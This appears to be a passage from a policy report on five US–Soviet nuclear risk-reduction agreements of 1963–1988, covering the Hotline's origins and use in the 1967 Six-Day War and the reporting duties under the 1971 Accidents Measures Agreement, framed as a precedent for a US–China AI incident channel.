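# US–Soviet risk-reduction agreements, 1963–1988, and what they suggest for US–China arrangements on AI

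## What are the five agreements, and what makes an understanding binding?

Between 1963 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed five agreements to keep a nuclear war from starting by mistake. The first, a 1963 memorandum of understanding, set up the Hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 covers nuclear accidents and false alarms. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covers how the two navies' ships and aircraft behave when they meet on or over the high seas. In 1987 the two countries created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in the two capitals that exchange notifications. The Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 requires each side to warn the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

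The five agreements are those that set up the working channels and the rules for incidents and launches. The two governments also signed texts modernising the Hotline in 1971 and 1984, and in 1973 they promised, in much broader terms, to consult each other if nuclear war seemed near. The five are a useful precedent now because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish an AI incident channel, a bilateral line for reporting AI incidents.

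### A war that neither side has chosen

The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which contains a short history and the 1971 text, lists four ways in which such a war might begin: a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised action. For example, a warhead might go off in a plane crash, a radar operator might mistake a test rocket for an attack, or an officer might fire without orders. On the day of the 1987 signing, President Reagan gave a shorter list, "accident, miscalculation, or misunderstanding" (Reagan Library, 1987).

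Messages can help most with the risk that one side misreads the other. On a warning screen, a test launch can look like the start of an attack. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes advance notice as a guardrail because the other side then knows that the launch is a test.

The five agreements are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which make military behaviour easier to read or predict without limiting forces. By contrast, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President Nixon signed in Moscow a day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, capped the defences that each side could build against incoming missiles. Either government could have honoured all five agreements while doubling its arsenal, and halving both arsenals would not have helped a duty officer in Moscow identify the object on the screen.

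That difference probably helps explain why such measures could go ahead when disarmament could not. The Stanley Center (2020) describes earlier nuclear arms control talks as fruitless, with Washington and Moscow seeing different risks and wanting different things. It counts the Hotline as the first exception.

None of the five agreements can stop a government that has decided to attack. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) includes surprise attack among the dangers a hotline is meant to reduce. A hotline may help a little, because a leader who fears an attack can ask the other leader about it, but the answer is reliable only if the other leader is honest.

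### Understandings, obligations and duties

The word "agreement" is confusing in this history because officials used it for both binding and non-binding steps. At the Geneva summit of November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to have experts explore the idea of nuclear risk reduction centres, according to the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. In May 1987 the White House announced that negotiators had "reached agreement" on establishing the centres and would refer the matter to both leaders for approval (Reagan Library, 1987). On 15 September 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a text, which was the only one of these steps that created a legal duty to set up the centres.

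In 1985 the leaders reached a political understanding, a shared position that governments state or act on without intending to be legally bound. Either side could have dropped the idea in 1986 without breaking a treaty. Article 1 of the 1987 text, which requires each party to establish a centre in its capital, is a signed obligation. A signed obligation is a duty in a text that both governments signed and meant to be binding in international law, whatever the text is called.

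A political statement can be repeated in a binding agreement without creating a duty. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The preambles of the 1987 and 1988 agreements repeat those words to explain the agreements' purpose, but the words do not require either country to do anything.

Obligations also differ in when they apply. A standing duty applies all the time. For example, the 1963 memorandum requires each government to keep its end of the Hotline working continuously. A triggered duty begins when a described event occurs or is planned. The 1988 agreement, which the State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* reproduces in full, requires a government planning to launch any intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) to give at least 24 hours' notice.

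Some triggers come with a qualifier, meaning words that narrow the trigger and leave judgment to the notifying party. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement requires a government to report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, but only if they "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", which that government decides for itself. Article 4 requires notice of a planned missile launch if the launch will extend beyond national territory in the direction of the other party. That condition depends on geography, not on the notifying party's judgment, and the other side may well be able to check it on its own radar.

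### Why a "memorandum of understanding" can bind

Governments today often use the title "memorandum of understanding" for texts they do not want to be binding, so the title of the 1963 text can mislead. Whether a text is binding under international law depends on whether the governments meant it to be, not on its title. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in 1969 and which largely wrote down existing custom, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation".

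The Hotline memorandum does not state an intent to be bound, so that intent has to be inferred, and the wording is some evidence of it. Each government "shall" take the necessary steps to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Under the annex, Moscow pays the whole lease of the telegraph circuit from Moscow to Helsinki, Washington pays the whole lease from Washington to London, and each pays half for the stretch between. Governments seldom write purely symbolic documents this way. President Kennedy (1963) called the text an "agreement" on the day it was signed, but this adds little because officials used the word loosely.

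The governments' later treatment of the memorandum is better evidence. The State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963) is number 5362 in Treaties and Other International Acts Series, the official American series for international agreements. That shows only the American view, but both governments registered the memorandum with the United Nations on 29 July 1963, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1965).

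Registering the memorandum in July 1963 did not make it binding. The UN Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement, and a government cannot invoke an unregistered one before a UN body. But according to a note by the Secretariat at the front of the United Nations volume, the Secretariat follows the position of the state submitting a text, and registration cannot give the text a status it did not already have. The registration is still relevant because the question is how Moscow and Washington regarded the memorandum, and it shows that both considered it an international agreement less than six weeks after they signed it.

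The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a political understanding, even though thirty-five governments signed it, including the American and the Soviet, and most were represented by their top leaders. It calls for 21 days' notice of large military manoeuvres, but it also states that it is not eligible for registration under the UN Charter. The Hotline memorandum, by contrast, was an obligation, although the men who signed it, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, were acting delegates to a disarmament committee in Geneva.

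### In force on the day of signature

All five texts took effect the day the two sides signed them. For the United States, each was an executive agreement, an international agreement that the president makes without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. American constitutional usage reserves "treaty" for agreements that go through that vote, but international law does not, which causes some confusion. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* calls the 1972 text a treaty, which is correct in the international sense but not in the American one. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* is number 7379 in the official series and gives the same date for signature and entry into force.

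The content of the five agreements made this route possible. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 barred the executive branch from committing the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its forces or armaments, except by treaty or with legislation from Congress. That restriction did not apply to promises to send messages, keep a teleprinter running or steer clear of another navy's ships.

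This saved considerable time. The two governments and Britain signed the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water on 5 August 1963. It needed the Senate's advice and took effect 66 days later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took 130 days, from 26 May to 3 October 1972, according to the dates in Russian Life's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (2012).

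A treaty that needed the Senate's consent could also go unratified. SALT II, the 1979 arms limitation treaty, would have required notice of some ICBM launches, but the United States never ratified the treaty. According to the State Department history, the requirement would not have covered submarine missiles or single launches within national territory. The 1988 executive agreement covers both.

A promise has the same force in international law whether or not the Senate approves it. Skipping the Senate may not make an agreement much easier to leave, either. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from it in 2001 without a Senate vote.

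### The five side by side

Less formal steps preceded each agreement. The Stanley Center dates the American working paper proposing the Hotline to 12 December 1962 and the Soviet acceptance to 5 April 1963. The 1971 agreement grew out of exploratory discussions alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), according to the State Department. The naval agreement followed an American proposal of talks in March 1968 and a Soviet acceptance in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The launch agreement began as clauses in the joint draft of a much larger treaty being negotiated in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). A White House account at the Reagan Library (1988) shows that the two sides finished it as a separate text only around the opening of the 1988 Moscow summit.

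| Agreement and date signed | Signatories (US; Soviet) | What came before | Main duty | Trigger | Channel | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 20 June 1963 | Charles Stelle; Semyon Tsarapkin | US working paper, December 1962; Soviet acceptance, April 1963 | Keep the link working continuously; deliver messages promptly to the head of government | None | The Hotline itself: a telegraph circuit, with radio in reserve | No clause |
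| Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | William Rogers; Andrei Gromyko | Exploratory discussions alongside SALT | Maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use; notify the other side of certain events | Unexplained nuclear incident, or unidentified objects or interference on warning systems (all with a qualifier); planned missile launch beyond national territory towards the other side | Hotline first for urgent messages; any means for the rest | Unlimited |
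| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | John Warner; Sergei Gorshkov | US proposal of talks, March 1968; Soviet acceptance, November 1970 | Avoid collisions; stay out of the other side's formations; keep surveillance ships at a safe distance | Planned action on the high seas that endangers ships or aircraft | Radio warnings to mariners and airmen; signals between ships | Three years, renewed automatically |
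| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers agreement, 15 September 1987 | George Shultz; Eduard Shevardnadze | Geneva summit, November 1985 | Set up and staff a centre; send listed notifications through it; meet at least once a year | None of its own | Facsimile link by satellite between the centres | Unlimited; 12 months' notice to end |
| Launch Notification Agreement, 31 May 1988 | George Shultz; Eduard Shevardnadze | Launch clauses in the START joint draft | Give the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead | Any planned ICBM or SLBM launch | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Unlimited; 12 months' notice to end |

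The Hotline and the centres are channels, and the duty to send particular messages over them comes mostly from the other three agreements. These differ a good deal in how much each side must tell the other. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016) notes that the naval agreement requires a warning 3 to 5 days ahead. That warning goes to all shipping and need not mention a missile. The notice required under the 1988 agreement gives Moscow or Washington less time but far more information.

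The entries under "what came before" differ in how far the two sides had committed themselves. In 1985 the two leaders shared a position on a specific idea, whereas in November 1970 the two sides had agreed on little more than that talking was worthwhile. The START clauses were part of a draft treaty, so they were closer to an unfinished obligation than to a political understanding.

The order of events tells us little about whether the understandings behind the five agreements caused the obligations that followed. In signing remarks reprinted by the American Presidency Project (1987), Shevardnadze called the 1987 agreement "a tangible step in the practical implementation" of an understanding, but a minister at a ceremony might well say so whether or not the understanding was the reason for the agreement. A shock such as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could have produced both an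 understanding and the text that followed it. A list of signed agreements also leaves out talks that produced none, such as the Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack, which met in Geneva in 1958 and recessed without conclusive results, according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (2021).

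## How did the Hotline come about, and what does it oblige each side to do?

The idea of a direct line between the two leaders was four years old when the Cuban missile crisis made it urgent. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested one to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). In 1960 Gorkin raised it with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, and John Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both expressed interest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but the Americans did not do so.

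Kennedy does not seem to have thought a hotline urgent. At a news conference on 23 July 1962, a reporter asked whether he planned a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy had no such plan and thought the problem was "a difference of viewpoint", not communications, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*.

### Slow messages in October 1962

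In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev were trying to settle a confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba by sending letters through their embassies. Staff had to translate, encode and telegraph each letter.

The best-documented delay is that of Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which pointed to a way out of the crisis. The American embassy's telegram, reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records that a messenger brought the letter to the embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. It also records that the letter went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours later. The embassy marked its telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time, so translation probably took a little over two hours and most of the delay came afterwards. Time magazine reported in 1963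 that some exchanges during the crisis took as long as seven hours, but this letter evidently took longer.

Both leaders resorted to public broadcasts. On 27 October the Soviet leadership, fearing an invasion of Cuba, read its next offer over the radio instead of waiting for translators and telegraph clerks, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The next day Kennedy answered another Soviet broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he told Khrushchev in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). The White House released his answer to the press at about the time it gave the Soviet embassy a copy. Radio was fast, but the two sides had to bargain in front of allies and the public, which makes an offer harder to adjust.

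The letters of 26 and 27 October also contradicted each other, since the second added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted. A direct line would have delivered the same two letters sooner and let Kennedy ask which one still applied.

### Separating the line from disarmament

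By the summer of 1962 both governments had put some version of the idea into their disarmament plans. According to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, an American programme of September 1961 proposed a commission to study the risks of war, including "failure of communication". An American treaty outline of April 1962 called for rapid and reliable communications among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 contained nothing on accidental war, but in July Moscow added a provision for improved communications.

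The Soviet Union, however, offered its measures only as part of a programme for general and complete disarmament, on which the two governments never agreed. As long as the link was one clause in such a treaty, it could not be set up until they had settled how to inspect and dismantle entire armed forces, even though it required only a few teleprinters.

On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva a working paper entitled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". It proposed several measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The committee's report to the United Nations lists the paper among "collateral measures", steps that states might agree on before general disarmament. The Soviet Union did not take up the offer immediately. In February 1963 it proposed that states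 renounce the use of foreign territory for strategic weapons. The United States would have given up far more than the Soviet Union under that proposal.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, accepted the link on 5 April 1963. The acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis, according to a memoir by Mason Willrich, cited by Miller. Willrich had drafted the American delegation's instructions. Tsarapkin and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, began direct talks on 9 April, according to an Associated Press report in Papers Past's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. They signed the agreement on 20 June.

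The Cuban missile crisis probably explains why both sides wanted the line by then. They could agree on it so quickly because it was separated from the disarmament programme, so neither Tsarapkin nor Stelle had to concede anything on inspection, bases or missiles.

### The circuits, the machines and the keys

The two governments chose teletype for the Hotline, which has never been a red telephone. An operator types a message on one machine, and another machine prints it at the far end. The governments had several reasons to prefer writing to speech. Kennedy thought a few heated words on a telephone might lead to war, according to Time. Simon and Simon add that planners worried about mistranslation and hasty decisions, and that writing gave leaders more time to think.

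The 1963 memorandum is three paragraphs long, and a technical annex sets out the equipment. The main circuit was a telegraph wire from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier let the operators coordinate and carried messages if the wire failed. Both circuits ran full-time and could carry messages in both directions at once.

Each side writes in its own language, so the receiving side translates. To allow this, each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters and a year's supply of spare parts, free of charge. The United States also supplied encoding machines for the Moscow end, and the Soviet Union paid for them.

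The machines encoded messages with paper tapes of key material. Each government prepared the tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave copies to the other side's embassy in its capital, so the American embassy in Moscow received the tapes that Washington needed to read Soviet messages. The 1971 annex specifies one-time tape, which means operators use each stretch of key only once. An eavesdropper cannot break such a code if the key is truly random and stays secret. The method probably also suited two governments that distrusted each other, because neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere.

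### What each side must do, and what it may choose to do

The 1963 memorandum gives each side two main duties. Each must keep the link working at all times and ensure "prompt delivery" of messages from the other side's leader. The second duty has practical effect only when the other leader chooses to send a message. The memorandum does not require either side to use the line, even after an accident, alert or missile launch.

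The memorandum establishes the link "for use in time of emergency", but neither it nor the annex defines an emergency. The Americans had deliberately left this open. In their working paper, they gave the example of a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but argued against listing every situation in advance. They also recommended that the two sides generally reserve the link for emergencies, so that other traffic would not make it less effective. The memorandum does not require a leader to answer a message or to tell the truth in one.

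The agreement sets no time limit for "prompt" delivery. The best account of how quickly messages were handled in practice is a formerly secret U.S. Department of Defense paper, *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977). The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, with others at the White House and near Fort Ritchie in Maryland. Staff could send a message of two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message usually took about ten minutes.

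The Pentagon did not know how a message travelled from the Moscow terminal to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. It could report only that experience suggested delivery was extremely rapid. Prompt delivery was half of what each side had agreed to, but each had to infer the other's compliance, mostly from how soon an answer came back.

Practice also drifted from the memorandum's wording. The memorandum refers to heads of government, but the 1977 paper describes a link to the General Secretary of the Communist Party. That was Brezhnev, while the head of government was still the premier, Alexei Kosygin. The operators linked the Hotline to the leader who held power in Moscow, which seems sensible because the channel was meant for whoever could order or stop a war.

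### First use, in 1963 or 1967

Accounts of the Hotline's first use differ because they count different events. Operators exchanged test messages in August 1963, and on 26 August the two sides declared the line in working order, according to Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*. It opened on 30 August. The first substantive message came almost four years later, on 5 June 1967, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

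Israel had gone to war with its Arab neighbours that morning. Moscow backed Egypt and Syria, and Washington had the most influence over Israel. Kosygin called for an immediate end to the fighting and urged the United States to press Israel. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara telephoned President Lyndon Johnson about the message at 7:57 a.m., and Johnson's answer went out at 8:57, according to the Johnson Library's notes to Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967). The texts were far shorter than Khrushchev's letter of 1962, but replying within an hour was still a great improvement on that exchange.

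The line had carried twenty messages by 10 June, none longer than 500 words. Simon and Simon, who examined each one, count nineteen between Kosygin and Johnson and one telegram from Rusk that the Americans sent again over the line.

Historians can trace the effects of some of the messages. On 6 June Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the war (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels to little effect. Simon and Simon found that Moscow then asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had joined the fighting. The ships reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from Soviet media. Kosygin did not tell Johnson this, however, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge after Moscow had dropped it.

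On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin, who had not yet heard. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This is probably the incident behind the official history's remark that Washington used the line to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements. Of the recorded uses, it is the closest to what the planners of 1962 had in mind, which was for one side to explain a sudden military event before the other could misread it.

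The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli troops were advancing in Syria. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take its own action, "including military", and that this could lead to a clash between the two powers. He also asked for Johnson's views. Six messages followed in little more than three hours. Johnson reported that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and asked Kosygin to press Syria, and Kosygin replied that he had just been in touch with Damascus. Johnson made no threat over the Hotline, but according to McNamara, whom Miller quotes, he meanwhile ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

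The fighting stopped that day, but the line was only part of the reason. Miller notes that Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. When Johnson met Kosygin two weeks later, he said that their messages had helped to "alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon agree only in part, since one of those messages had made the situation worse. They also point out that neither side used the line from 12 May to 4 June, while the crisis was building and a message might have done more good. The memorandum left the two leaders to decide whether to use it.

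Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes of use during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access to the messages from only this one. The official history also mentions the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Participants reported several other cases. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that he and an aide drafted a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message as president over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Politicians may be more likely to recall their stern messages than their routine ones, so these cases are a poor guide to the typical message.

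### Threats, deception and haste

The main criticism of hotlines is that a line built to calm a crisis can be used just as easily to send a threat, as Kosygin's ultimatum and Kissinger's pressure illustrate. Miller quotes Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who warns that hotlines can be "vehicles for propaganda and deception", and a Chatham House report, which argues that they work only when each side trusts the other to want a way out.

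The Soviet Union may have used the Hotline to deceive the United States on the line's first day of real use, 5 June 1967. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's message of that day before the Six-Day War began and sent it to buy time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand and remarked that the line might soon be needed. His message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, and Simon and Simon concede that Soviet officials may not have known that Syria and Jordan were fighting.

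Miller replies that governments can use a hotline well or badly, and that it is still "an insurance policy worth having". This seems right about threats. Moscow had already issued a veiled public threat on 9 June 1967 and broken off relations with Israel before Kosygin's ultimatum arrived, so it could make threats without the teletype. The teletype let Johnson answer privately and within the hour. Miller's reply is weaker on deception, because a false message on a leader's own line may get more attention than the same message from an ambassador.

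A more serious objection is that the Hotline can rush decisions. On 10 June Moscow also told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to find out from an American official how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time the two men met for lunch, the leaders' exchange had made the question moot. If that exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do before Sedov could report back. A fast link can also remove useful ambiguity. In October 1962 Kennedy's public reply responded to the terms in Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the demand about Turkey in the second. If Kennedy had been able to ask immediately which letter counted, he might have received an answer he didn't want.

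### Satellites, facsimile and e-mail

The two governments have updated the link several times without changing the basic duties. The memorandum makes this easy because its annex lets the agencies that run the link settle technical matters between themselves. For larger changes, the governments have added to the 1963 text.

The first large change came on 30 September 1971, when the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits because they doubted that the land and radio links would survive a crisis. One circuit ran through Intelsat, an international system, and the other through the Soviet Molniya satellites. Under the *Annex to the Agreement* of 1971, each side had to set up several terminals and operate a ground station on its own soil for the satellite system the other side provided. The 1963 agreement stayed in force except where the new one modified it, and the old circuits had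 to keep running until both sides agreed they were unnecessary.

Keeping the old circuits proved useful because the satellite circuits did not enter service until January 1978, more than six years after the 1971 agreement. The two sides then shut down the radio circuit and kept the wire as a backup.

President Reagan proposed the second upgrade in May 1983, after a study that Congress had ordered. Talks opened in Moscow that August and ran for four rounds, according to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1984). They continued through the winter, after the Soviet delegation had walked out of the negotiations on medium-range missiles. On 17 July 1984 the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes agreeing to add facsimile machines, which could send maps and charts as well as text. The notes specify the transmission speed and even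 the size of the floppy disks that held the encryption keys. They also provide for further reviews as technology advances. The machines entered service in 1986.

E-mail followed on 1 January 2008, over a dedicated computer network. Writing in 2020, Miller described the link as continuously in operation since 1963.

It is still unclear whether the line, even with these upgrades, would survive the start of a nuclear war. Miller cites a Harvard group that doubted in 1983 that it would outlast "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, reached much the same conclusion in 1991. This matters less for preventing a war, when the cables and ground stations are still intact, than for ending one. Schelling thought the line's most important use was to let two leaders who had stumbled into a nuclear war arrange to stop it.

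## What events must be reported under the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement?

The 1963 memorandum let each leader decide whether to use the Hotline. The Accidents Measures Agreement, which Secretary of State William Rogers and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed in Washington on 30 September 1971, limited that choice by listing events that each government must report to the other. For most of these events, the duty depends on how dangerous the reporting government thinks the event is.

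### A side subject at the missile talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969, were mainly about limiting long-range missiles and missile defences. In the early sessions the delegations also discussed accidental war, and according to the State Department, both sides were concerned enough about it that an agreement seemed possible.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted different agreements. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, set out Moscow's wishes in Vienna in April 1970, and his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, cabled home a summary. Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970) quotes that summary in a footnote. Semenov wanted measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, "taken jointly and individually", and agreed courses of action in case one happened. He also wanted measures against a "provocative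 attack by a third party", meaning an attack by another country that might draw both sides into a war. His only concrete example was a geographic limit on missile submarine patrols, which would have been a restriction on forces.

The idea about third parties became more ambitious that summer, when Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert. On 9 July Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, discussed the note with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger thought it "seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts.

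American officials connected provocative attacks with China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on their common border in 1969. In June 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that by a limited agreement Moscow meant one restricting missile defences to protection against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside that sentence, according to the source notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The index to the same collection lists three staff memoranda on provocative attacks under its entry for China. This is evidence of how Washington understood the proposal, and Moscow may also have had other countries in mind.

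Kissinger separated the technical means of notifying the other side of an accident from the cooperative arrangements that Moscow was suggesting to prevent accidental war. Washington was already studying the technical means, and he expected no undue difficulty there. But he thought the cooperative arrangements would significantly change international relations as they had stood since the Second World War. He told Dobrynin that Nixon considered this too important politically for SALT and wanted to take it up at a higher level. In effect, the United States was refusing to negotiate on joint action at SALT, where Moscow had proposed it.

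Dobrynin said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the clause, that he had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would drop it if Washington wished. Yet in Kissinger's record, Dobrynin also describes an agreement on provocative attack as the major political fact for the Soviet Union. Moscow may have cared more about the principle than the wording, or Kissinger's summary may be imprecise. The index lists provocative attacks again among the subjects of the Helsinki round that winter, so Dobrynin's offer did not end the discussion.

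The signed agreement contains nothing on joint action. Its preamble describes the agreement as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", which was probably meant to reassure China, America's allies or both. By then the Americans had another reason to avoid anything resembling a pact against Beijing, because Nixon had announced in July 1971 that he would visit China.

### Signing before the missile treaties

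In July 1970 the Soviet proposals on accidents were part of a partial agreement that would have limited missile defences and left offensive missiles for later. Kissinger rejected it because Nixon had decided that both had to be limited together. The accident measures were therefore tied to a larger agreement, much as the Hotline had been in 1962, when it was one clause in a plan for general disarmament.

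The delegations gave the subject to two special working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the Hotline. The groups could make progress while the main talks were stuck. In December 1970 Washington was still deciding how to respond to Soviet demands for limits on American nuclear aircraft based within reach of the Soviet Union. At a White House meeting that month, Kissinger supported offering a joint study of the Hotline so that "at least one thing would come out of Helsinki", according to the National Security Council's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970). The same reasoning would have made an accidents agreement attractive.

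The US government was slow to allow separate agreements on weapons. In March 1971 the delegation's instructions still ruled out a separate agreement on missile defence, according to a staff paraphrase in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSDM 102* (1971). By the summer the working groups had settled the main issues in their own texts, and the White House had to decide whether to hold those texts back too.

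The administration decided not to hold back the accidents agreement until the other SALT agreements were complete. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971) contains the order of 4 August, which allowed Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States was ready to conclude an executive agreement "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT". He could initial the text once Washington had approved it, but the signing had to wait until the administration had consulted its allies and Congress. Rogers and Gromyko signed the agreement eight weeks after the order, almost eight months before the first SALT agreements on weapons were signed.

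### Safeguards that each side judges for itself

Article 1 deals with prevention. Each government must "maintain and … improve, as it deems necessary" its existing arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. This duty is ongoing but weak, because the article sets no technical standard and doesn't require either side to describe its safeguards or let the other inspect them.

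Article 1 refers to "organizational and technical" arrangements, the phrase Semenov had used in Vienna. Semenov had wanted the two governments to take some of these measures jointly, but the article leaves each to act alone. This was probably unavoidable, because safeguards include the codes, locks and procedures that control who can fire a weapon. A government that revealed them might help an enemy bypass them or stop that government from firing its weapons at all.

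### Three articles on notification

Articles 2, 3 and 4 contain the triggered duties. Article 3 covers two rather different events, which the table separates.

| Event | Qualifier or condition | Time limit | Who judges | What the notice must contain | Can the other side observe the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2: accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | It "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" | Immediately | The government that knows of the incident | Not specified | Usually if a weapon explodes; often not if it fails to |
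| Article 3: missile warning systems detect unidentified objects | The same risk, but of war "between the two countries" | Immediately | The government whose systems detect them | Not specified | It may see the object, but not the other side's warning screens |
| Article 3: signs of interference with warning systems or their communications | The same as for unidentified objects | Immediately | The government whose systems are affected | Not specified | Probably only if it is causing the interference |
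| Article 4: planned missile launch | The flight will go beyond national territory in the direction of the other party | In advance, with no minimum | The government planning the launch | Not specified | It can see the launch but not the plan |

A "possible" detonation is enough to trigger Article 2, but only if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. Suppose that an American bomber carrying a nuclear weapon crashes accidentally in Montana and the weapon burns without exploding. For a while, a detonation may be a real possibility, but Washington might reasonably conclude that the fire could not create a risk of nuclear war and that it did not have to notify Moscow. If the same bomber crashed near the Soviet border, Washington would probably have to notify Moscow.

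Soviet officials might never learn about the Montana crash, so they could not challenge Washington's judgment. A full nuclear explosion is much harder to hide because seismographs and satellites can detect it. The duty to report is therefore easiest to enforce after such an explosion. Notice would still be useful then, because instruments that detect an explosion may not show whether it was an accident.

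Article 2 also requires the party whose weapon is involved to immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without its causing damage. A government whose missile had been launched by accident would presumably have to try to destroy it in flight if it could, but the agreement does not require either side to fit its missiles with equipment for doing so.

The first sentence of the article is not limited to American and Soviet weapons. If a third country's weapon exploded without explanation and the explosion could lead to nuclear war, both governments would seem to have to notify each other. The agreement comes no closer than this to addressing Semenov's worry about provocation, and it requires only notification. The drafters may not have intended to cover third countries' weapons at all, since the next sentence is written as if the weapon belongs to one of the parties.

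### Reporting what a warning screen shows

Article 3 requires the side that is alarmed to notify the other. If American radar detects an unidentified object, Washington must tell Moscow, which may know that the object is a stray Soviet rocket. Without that notice, Soviet officials could not know that their rocket had caused alarm. The article's weakness is that it does not require Moscow to reply.

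A government also has reasons not to report. Reporting an unidentified object reveals something about what its radar can detect, and reporting interference means admitting that its warning system may be failing. That admission would be especially dangerous if the other side were preparing an attack. The duty is therefore hardest to meet when trust is lowest, and a failure to report is very hard to prove because the evidence is held in that government's own warning centre.

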